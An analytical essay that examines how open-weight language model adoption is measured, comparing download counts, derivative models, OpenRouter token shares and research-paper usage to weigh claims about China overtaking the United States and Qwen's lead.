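An invented example with 100 downloads shows how much the choice matters. Chinese and American developers' own repositories receive 30 downloads each. An American chip company's versions of Chinese models, adapted to its hardware, receive 10. An online group's compressed copies receive the other 30, of which 20 are downloads of Chinese models and 10 of American ones.

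| Rule | China | US | No country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit the uploader | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Credit the uploader, leave out the online group | 43% | 57% | – |
| Credit the original developer | 60% | 40% | 0% |

China's share doubles from the first row to the last, and China goes from ten points behind the United States to twenty points ahead, even though the underlying downloads are the same.

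Longpre and colleagues credited downloads to the original developer in their charts of national shares over time, but to the uploader in the ranking that gives China 17.1%. Crediting copies to the original developer could therefore change China's share a lot. The account lmstudio-community alone had 16.4% of downloads, and each tenth of those that went to copies of Chinese models would add about 1.6 points to the Chinese share.

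Germany is a real example of this effect. It had 0.4% of downloads in the ranking, but Longpre and colleagues call it a prominent contributor in the charts that credit the original developer. The difference is probably due to hobbyists around the world adapting image models that German groups first published.

It's harder to predict whether China or the United States would gain more from crediting copies to the original developer. In The Stochastic Parrot's count for September 2025, this seemed to help Qwen's rivals more than Qwen. Lambert and Brand mostly avoid the question by leaving out repackaged copies.

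### When China passed the United States

Lambert and Brand estimate that China passed the United States in cumulative downloads in late July 2025. China was 80 million downloads behind at the end of February and 23 million ahead at the end of July, an average gain of 21 million a month. Chinese models must therefore have been getting more downloads per month than American ones well before they led in total downloads. Over the following seven months, the lead grew by about 58 million a month and reached 428 million.

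The crossing may have come somewhat earlier than late July. A lead of 23 million takes about twelve days to build if it grows by 58 million a month, and more than a month if it grows by 21 million a month.

The crossing date also falls close to a change in the data. For the period up to 10 July 2025, Lambert and Brand relied on filtered historical counts for only six developers (two Chinese, three American and one French). The filter probably removed most of the roughly 50 million early downloads of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Restoring them would put the crossing about two months earlier, in May, unless the filter removed as many downloads of American models. The later growth of the lead leaves little doubt that Chinese models moved ahead, but this evidence can't date the crossing more precisely than the summer of 2025.

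The date when China passed the United States depends on which downloads are counted. In Longpre and colleagues' data, China was ahead in downloads of models created in the year to August 2025 but far behind in all-time downloads. Hugging Face wrote in March 2026 that China had passed the United States in both "monthly downloads and overall downloads". "Overall" more likely meant the total for the past year than every download since 2020, because China would otherwise have had to make up a more than fourfold deficit in about half a year.

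### China without Qwen

Qwen had 942.1 million, or 82%, of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads in Lambert and Brand's count. All other Chinese developers together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total.

| Cumulative downloads to March 2026 | China | US | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tracked models | 1,150 million (56%) | 723 million (35%) | 163 million (8%) |
| Without Qwen | 208 million (19%) | 723 million (66%) | 163 million (15%) |
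| Without Qwen and Llama | 208 million (34%) | 247 million (40%) | 163 million (26%) |

The second row is unfair to China because it removes the most popular Chinese family but keeps the most popular American one, Llama. Llama had 476.0 million downloads, about two thirds of the American total. With both families removed, the United States leads China by only 39 million downloads. Both countries' totals depend heavily on a single company, but China's does so more than the United States'.

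If Qwen's total dates from 27 March instead of 1 March, which is less likely, Qwen had about 800 million downloads at the start of the month. The other Chinese developers would then have had about 350 million, still less than half the American total.

DeepSeek accounts for most of the 208 million downloads. It had 128.2 million by the end of December and was adding 13 to 15 million a month, which would bring it to about 155 million by March. That leaves roughly 50 million for the other eleven Chinese developers on the list, including ByteDance, Baidu, Tencent, Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax. Nvidia, Ai2 and IBM together had about as many downloads since August 2025.

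Deduplicated counts divide the Chinese share differently, with DeepSeek contributing 9.6 points of the 17.1%, Qwen 4.6 and all other Chinese developers 2.9. Without Qwen, China would have had 12.5 points to the American 15.8, so its lead depends on Qwen in these counts too, but even more on DeepSeek.

### More Chinese developers, more releases

The number of Chinese companies publishing open models grew quickly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Hugging Face counted no releases by Baidu on the Hub in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. ByteDance and Tencent each had eight to nine times as many releases in 2025 as in 2024. The leading American organisations had published more repositories in total, but their output grew more slowly.

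These companies had different reasons for publishing, as Hugging Face described in February 2026:

- Baidu had favoured closed models for years, and its chief executive had openly spoken against open source. It then released the Ernie 4.5 models, which also helped to promote its own AI chips and programming tools.
- Tencent first built DeepSeek's models into its consumer products. From May 2025 it released more of its own, mainly for images, video and 3D objects.
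- ByteDance published selected models, such as one that operates computer programs by looking at the screen, while its main business remained its apps. Its chatbot Doubao had more than 100 million daily users in December 2025.
- Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax released Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and MiniMax M2 within months of R1.
- Consumer companies such as the phone maker Xiaomi and the delivery service Meituan began to train and publish models suited to their own businesses.

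Hugging Face presents R1 as the catalyst for Chinese open releases. The timing supports this, as does Tencent's move from using DeepSeek's models to publishing its own. But Alibaba accounts for most Chinese downloads, and its open releases began in 2023, before R1.

The new releases have so far added little to the Chinese share. In Lambert and Brand's count, eleven developers had roughly 50 million downloads between them, about 4% of the Chinese total. That count leaves out the kinds of model Tencent concentrated on, but the 2.9% for smaller Chinese developers in Longpre and colleagues' data includes them. Those data end in August 2025, when many of the new models were weeks or months old, so they understate the new publishers' later downloads.

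The number of releases is a poor predictor of downloads. According to 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of the models on the Hub had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads by the end of July 2026, and 1.5% of the repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. A single small Qwen model can noticeably change China's share of downloads, even though 100 new models from Baidu could have hardly any effect on it.

### Headquarters as a test of nationality

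Both studies assign a model to the country where its developer is headquartered. Lambert and Brand call this "an imperfect proxy" because it ignores where the people who built the model come from. Longpre and colleagues add that it cannot represent companies with teams in several countries, or uploads by someone other than the original developer.

Sources can disagree even about where a developer is based. Lambert and Brand list Hugging Face's own SmolLM models as European, while Guangming Online describes the company as based in New York. Which label is used hardly affects the comparison between China and the United States, because the most popular SmolLM model had 13 million downloads by May 2026, less than 1% of the worldwide total. It matters more for Europe, which had only 163 million downloads in March.

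American models built on Chinese ones are harder to classify. According to 华尔街见闻's account of Hugging Face's Summer 2026 report, most American open models above 100 billion parameters released between January and July were Chinese models that their publishers had fine-tuned, compressed, converted to another format or adapted to particular hardware. The American chip company AMD uploaded many such conversions but no original model of that size. AMD and Nvidia each published more than 200 new repositories in those seven months, far more than other American organisations.

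Counting downloads by the uploader's headquarters treats AMD's converted models as American. That is reasonable for measuring which companies distribute models, but misleading for measuring how much Americans rely on Chinese research, because AMD changed the format and a Chinese laboratory did the expensive training. Crediting the original developer corrects this, but it treats simple conversion and further training the same way, so an American company could spend millions of dollars improving a Chinese model and receive no credit for any download.

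The same problem exists in the other direction. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which is Meta's Llama after further training by DeepSeek, had 4.6 million downloads by May 2026. Lambert and Brand count it as Chinese, but a rule that traces each model back to its origin would make it American. That rule would also have counted the early Chinese models based on Llama as American. Today it would more often raise China's share, and not only by reclassifying American models. *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026) cites a South Korean study in which 49.3% of the models that South Korean accounts published between January and August were based on Chinese ones.

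Some American products built on Chinese models barely affect these shares. Interconnects reports that Composer, the model behind the American programming tool Cursor, is a fine-tuned version of a large Chinese model. Cursor's developers needed to download the original only once, and programmers who use Composer through Cursor don't add to either country's download count.

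## Whether downloads show which models are used

Qwen's large lead in downloads fits what researchers report using in their papers, but not the traffic at OpenRouter, a service through which programmers pay to use models running on other companies' servers. DeepSeek's models processed the most text there in January 2026, and Qwen's had less than half DeepSeek's share. Both measures do show a large Chinese lead among open-weight models.

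### From a download to use

Reading AIBase's ranking as a ranking of use requires several assumptions, and each can fail:

- The requests came from people who wanted to run the models. Much of the Hub's traffic is automated, and Praas and colleagues add that some users download a model repeatedly to raise its count.
- Those people went on to run the models. Someone can also download a model, try it for five minutes and delete it.
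- A model with twice as many downloads did about twice as much work. A company that keeps its own copy can answer millions of questions after one download.
- Use that the Hub does not record followed the same pattern. According to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model, by a smaller margin*, Hugging Face warns that its counts omit private deployments, models from other platforms and use through an API, which is paid access to a model on someone else's servers.

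These errors can distort comparisons between families because they depend on model size. Suppose 10,000 people use a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 10,000 others use one with 671 billion. The small model runs on a laptop, so each person downloads a copy. The large one needs a costly server, so its users may all go through five hosting companies, which need five copies. The small model would then have 2,000 times as many downloads for the same number of users. Lambert and Brand nevertheless think the errors affect every family almost equally, and write that the relations between models "largely hold" outside the Hub.

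### The case for downloads

At Interconnects, Lambert called downloads a "very noisy" metric but the best available. Lambert and Brand defend the metric more firmly in their April report. They say all available usage data is "strongly correlated" with downloads and has a similar distribution, but they give no correlation coefficient. Their own OpenRouter figures show a similar trend for China but a very different distribution among companies.

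Longpre and colleagues at first called their filtered downloads "by far the most reliable metric" and described a developer's share of those downloads as market share. In a later version, they changed that term to "download-based usage share" and treated downloads as a proxy for "relative attention and reuse". They no longer claim to measure economic power, and they say that downloads do not directly measure deployment, API calls or revenue.

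They decided against using OpenRouter's data because the service has a limited range of models and users and attracts extra traffic for models that have no API elsewhere. Those are good reasons not to rank models by OpenRouter alone, but they do not show that downloads measure use accurately. The defence also applies only to filtered downloads, in which DeepSeek came out ahead of Qwen, so it does not support AIBase's ranking, which almost certainly used the public counts.

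### Derivative models

Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model. Lambert and Brand count derivatives as follows:

1. They read the tag in which an uploader names the original model.
2. They keep a derivative only if the original is on their list of language models.
3. They drop derivatives with five or fewer lifetime downloads.
4. They drop copies that merely repackage a model for home computers.

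By this count, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. All Chinese models together had 70% that month, so DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and the other Chinese developers shared at most two percentage points, allowing for rounding. Qwen's lead is therefore larger in derivatives than in downloads.

Hugging Face's total of 151,448 Qwen derivatives in August 2026 put Google second with 82,506, according to the passage that Constellation Research quotes. An undated table from Hugging Face, probably from around May 2026 to judge by its slightly lower total for Qwen, divides the derivatives by type:

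| Developer | All derivatives | Adapters | Fine-tuned models | Quantized versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 94,320 | 28,908 | 9,564 |
| Google | 74,703 | 38,865 | 32,433 | 3,187 |
| Meta (two accounts) | 52,934 | 14,849 | 33,112 | 4,028 |

An adapter is a small file of extra parameters that someone trains while leaving the original model unchanged. Making one takes much less computing than fully fine-tuning a model, and one person can produce many. Adapters make up 70% of Qwen's derivatives. Qwen ranks third in fine-tuned models, behind Meta and Google, but those two companies' figures probably include many derivatives of older models for search and sorting, which Lambert and Brand exclude.

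Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 derivatives probably rests on a broader definition. Counting every model with a Qwen tag raised Hugging Face's earlier total by more than three quarters. The same increase would bring the August count to about 268,000, and derivatives on ModelScope could account for the rest. Some of the difference may also come from derivatives credited to Unsloth, a community account that prepares models for fine-tuning and was the third-largest source of derivatives in August. Someone who adapts Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model may name Unsloth's version as the original.

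The rate of new Qwen derivatives stayed steady through July 2026, while Qwen's monthly downloads rose steeply. If more people building on Qwen had caused the rise, the rate of new derivatives should have risen too. The extra downloads more likely came from people running existing models or from automated requests.

Agreement between derivative counts and download counts is weak evidence about use in general, because the two measures share several biases. Both come from the Hub, and both favour small models, which are easier to train and download. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its customers' letters has good reason not to upload the result, so the derivative counts may miss it.

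### Tokens at OpenRouter

OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, counts the tokens (words or pieces of words) that each model processes. This measures use more directly than a download count does, because a model processes tokens only when someone uses it.

The company gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for the ten open models that processed the most tokens. Chinese models' share of these tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. The share of DeepSeek's V3 and R1 peaked at 75.6% in June 2025. By January, DeepSeek's share had fallen to 31.1%, and the phone maker Xiaomi had 27.2%.

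Lambert and Brand do not give Qwen's share of the tokens in their text, but it was at most 14.4%. That is what remained for all other Chinese developers after DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which together had 58.3%. Even at 14.4%, Qwen would have had less than half as much as DeepSeek.

Counting only the top ten models understates the share of any developer whose usage is spread over many models, as Lambert and Brand acknowledge, and Qwen is one such developer. For example, if one developer had twelve models processing 4 billion tokens each (48 billion in total) and other developers had ten models processing 5 billion each (50 billion in total), the first developer would handle almost half the tokens but have a share of zero in the top ten. Similarly, Meta's share fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August because no Llama model was still in the top ten, but some customers may have kept using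 one.

Token counts also depend on the task. A program that reads a company's entire source code before changing it can use a million tokens, while sorting an email may take a few hundred. A few programmers running programs like this can use more tokens than thousands of people doing small tasks. OpenRouter records nothing when someone runs a model on a laptop, which is how many people would use Qwen's smallest models.

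Lambert and Brand see the rise of Chinese models on OpenRouter as confirming the trend in downloads, but it does so only at the level of countries. Qwen accounts for 82% of downloads of Chinese models in their data, while DeepSeek and Xiaomi account for 80% of the tokens from Chinese models in the January top ten. The models behind the two results also differ greatly in size.

### Heavy use with few downloads

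Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash is the clearest case of a model that people used heavily but downloaded little. Xiaomi released it in December 2025, and by January it accounted for 27.2% of the tokens in OpenRouter's top ten. Lambert and Brand found no corresponding rise in its downloads.

The model has 309 billion parameters, far too many for a home computer. Its mixture-of-experts design uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek's R1, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion. Such a model needs a lot of memory but relatively little computation, so it suits a hosting company, which can keep it loaded and serve many customers from a few downloads.

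By a rough calculation, MiMo-V2-Flash had far fewer downloads than its share of tokens would suggest. DeepSeek averaged 13 to 15 million downloads a month around that time and had 31.1% of the tokens in January. At the same ratio of downloads to tokens, MiMo-V2-Flash would have had 11 to 13 million downloads in January alone. But it had at most about 3.8 million in its first five months, because it was not among the ten most downloaded models above 250 billion parameters on 23 May, when the tenth had 3.8 million.

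The cause of the surge is unclear. A low price or a free trial could attract many programmers quickly, because changing models at such a service usually takes little more than changing a name in a program. Lambert and Brand's token series ends in January, so it does not show whether the customers stayed. Chinese models would still have led without this one, with about 62% of the remaining tokens.

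### Models in research papers

Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, measured use without relying on the Hub or on a hosting service. Dunivin searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles for language models that their authors had used, in four steps:

1. A program searched for the names of 98 model families, including spelling variants and version numbers.
2. For names with other meanings, such as Gemini or Falcon, a trained classifier judged whether the passage referred to the language model.
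3. Another classifier judged whether the authors had used the model or only mentioned it.
4. A last classifier removed statements about using AI to write or edit the article.

This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin then separated papers that used one model family from those that used several. Authors who compare many models will include Qwen because it is well known, whereas authors who use only one family have chosen it over the others.

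In the first half of 2026, 16,125 papers used a single model family, and in 7,097 of them that family was open-weight. Of those 7,097 papers, 3,544 (49.9%) used Qwen, 1,382 used Llama and 482 used DeepSeek. Qwen was also the most common open-weight family in papers that used several families, appearing in 62% of them, compared with 41% for Llama and 26% for DeepSeek.

The classifiers make mistakes. The one that separated use from mention agreed with its training labels 89% of the time. Those labels came from another language model, which Dunivin had first checked against 150 hand-coded passages. A paper counts as using a family if the classifier marks even one passage as use, so a family mentioned in many passages has more chances to be counted wrongly. These errors are unlikely to explain Qwen's lead of more than two to one over Llama.

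A more serious limit is that the papers show what scientists use, and scientists' needs differ from those of a shop or a bank. More than half of the single-family papers are in computer science. Publication also takes time, and Dunivin expects OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Moonshot's newer Kimi models to appear more often in the coming year.

Dunivin also examined where the authors work. After adjusting for date and research field, the study estimates these shares of single-family papers for 2026:

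| Authors | Chinese open-weight models | Other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| At least one at a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% |
| No known link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% |

Researchers outside China in this sample still chose non-Chinese open-weight models twice as often as Chinese ones, so Chinese institutions are a major reason Qwen ranks first. The estimate is uncertain because Dunivin considered only first and last authors and could identify a country for only 39.5% of the Qwen papers from 2026. If papers by Qwen users outside China were missing more often than papers by Llama users, the 9.2% is too low.

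### Where the measures agree

The next table compares these measures with the download counts. The percentages in each row are shares of a different total, so they are comparable within a row but only roughly between rows. The "Deduplicated downloads" figures cover models of all kinds, and uploaders without a country account for half or more of the total.

| Measure | Period | Chinese models | Qwen | DeepSeek | Llama |
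|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of tracked language models | November 2023 to February 2026 | 56% | 46% | about 8% | 23% |
| Deduplicated downloads of new models | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 4.6% | 9.6% | under 2.2% |
| New derivatives | February 2026 | 70% | 69% | at most 2% | 11% |
| Tokens in OpenRouter's top ten | January 2026 | 72.7% | at most 14.4% | 31.1% | 0% |
| Open-weight choices in single-family papers | January to June 2026 | 60.5% | 49.9% | 6.8% | 19.5% |

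In every row, Chinese models lead those from other countries, though only narrowly in deduplicated downloads. Qwen ranks first in raw downloads, derivatives and papers, but behind DeepSeek in deduplicated downloads and tokens.

The best evidence that downloads reflect use is that Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek have almost the same shares of raw downloads as of papers. Automated tests add to downloads but not to papers, so automated requests are unlikely to account for all of Qwen's lead. The match may be partly coincidence, since the two measures cover different periods. Researchers also resemble the Hub's other users more than a hosting company's customers do, because they often want a model small enough to run and modify on their own machines.

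DeepSeek leads in the two measures that give the least weight to repeated requests for small models. Hub data are a reasonable guide to which models people download and adapt, but finding out which open models process the most text requires records from hosting companies, and OpenRouter is only one of them.

### The most used and the most capable

Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, because users of open models choose the best one by default. That may be true on OpenRouter, where a large model is as easy to use as a small one. But this cannot explain most of Qwen's downloads, which are of small models.

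In late 2026, some of the strongest open-weight models came from companies that had few downloads in AIBase's comparison. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each solved 69% of the tasks in DeepSWE, a software engineering test, according to 凤凰网's account of Hugging Face's autumn report. In the same account, GLM-5.2 did better than Claude Fable 5, a closed model from Anthropic, at designing a web page in one attempt. GLM-5.2's listed price was $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Claude Fable 5.

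The best open models were slightly behind the best closed ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September, closed models held the top four places in an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and open models held the next four. Mozilla put the gap at about four months, and Hugging Face's autumn report put it at two to five months.

Likes on the Hub are a poor guide to downloads too. The AI Wire reports that only one model was among both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked in Hugging Face's August analysis. The heavily downloaded search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had just 5,156 likes.

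### What people conclude from the ranking

In August 2026, Fortune wrote that Alibaba's downloads had made its models "the world's No. 1 artificial-intelligence model". Downloads cannot establish this, because closed models such as those behind ChatGPT cannot be downloaded. In Dunivin's data for 2026, OpenAI's GPT models appeared in 44.2% of single-family papers and Qwen in 22.0%. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, citing Mozilla, reports that open models account for 20% of tokens used and 4% of revenue. Showing that any model ranks first among all AI models would require comparable usage figures from the companies that run closed ones.

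The number of Qwen derivatives is not enough to support AIBase's statement that Qwen had "tens of thousands of real-world applications", because a derivative may be a student's exercise that nobody else ever ran. 华尔街见闻 reports that 14.4% of all models on the Hub had at least 200 lifetime downloads by the end of July 2026. If the same proportion held for Qwen's 151,448 derivatives, about 22,000 of them would have had at least 200 downloads. The number of applications could be much higher, because a product can use an unmodified Qwen model, or much lower, because most derivatives probably never become part of a product.

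To support the claim, someone would have to define what counts as an application and then look for examples. They could search public software for programs that load a Qwen model, remove tests and abandoned projects, and check a random sample by hand. This would miss private software, so they would also need to survey companies.

Hugging Face concluded more cautiously in August that Qwen had become "part of the default workflow" for developers choosing models to fine-tune and deploy. The derivative counts support the claim about fine-tuning but provide little evidence about deployment, most of which happens outside the Hub.

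Lambert's ATOM Project uses the ranking to argue that the United States has fallen behind and needs more open models. Lambert wrote at Interconnects that Chinese open models were putting growing pressure on the American AI economy. The download counts show that American developers lost their lead among open models. The case for acting on this also depends on how much Americans rely on Chinese models, how hard those models would be to replace, and what harm relying on them could do.

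Worldwide downloads are weak evidence of how much Americans rely on Chinese models. Hugging Face found that people typically use models most in the region where they were made, and Dunivin's results for researchers fit that pattern. Most large American open models in early 2026 used a Chinese model as their base, which is more relevant, although it involves far fewer people. Lambert's observation that many American startups fine-tune large Chinese models for their products is also more relevant. A survey of which models such companies use, and why, would be better evidence than either.

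Customers of hosting services seem able to replace a model easily. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek's share of tokens fell by more than half between June 2025 and January 2026, and Llama left the top ten within seven months of its peak. A company that has spent months adapting a model to its own data would find switching harder. Neither downloads nor tokens measure the harm that might follow from relying on Chinese models. Assessing that harm would require testing the models' security and considering what would happen if Chinese developers stopped releasing new ones.

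The choice of measure also affects what an American programme should build. Releasing many good small models is the obvious way to overtake Qwen in downloads, but if the aim is to give startups an American alternative for demanding work, the money should go to large models. Lambert considered Qwen almost impossible to overtake overall in 2026 and saw an opening only among large models. Lambert also thought, because GPT-OSS was strong, that the United States could again have the most capable open models that year, even if people used them far less.
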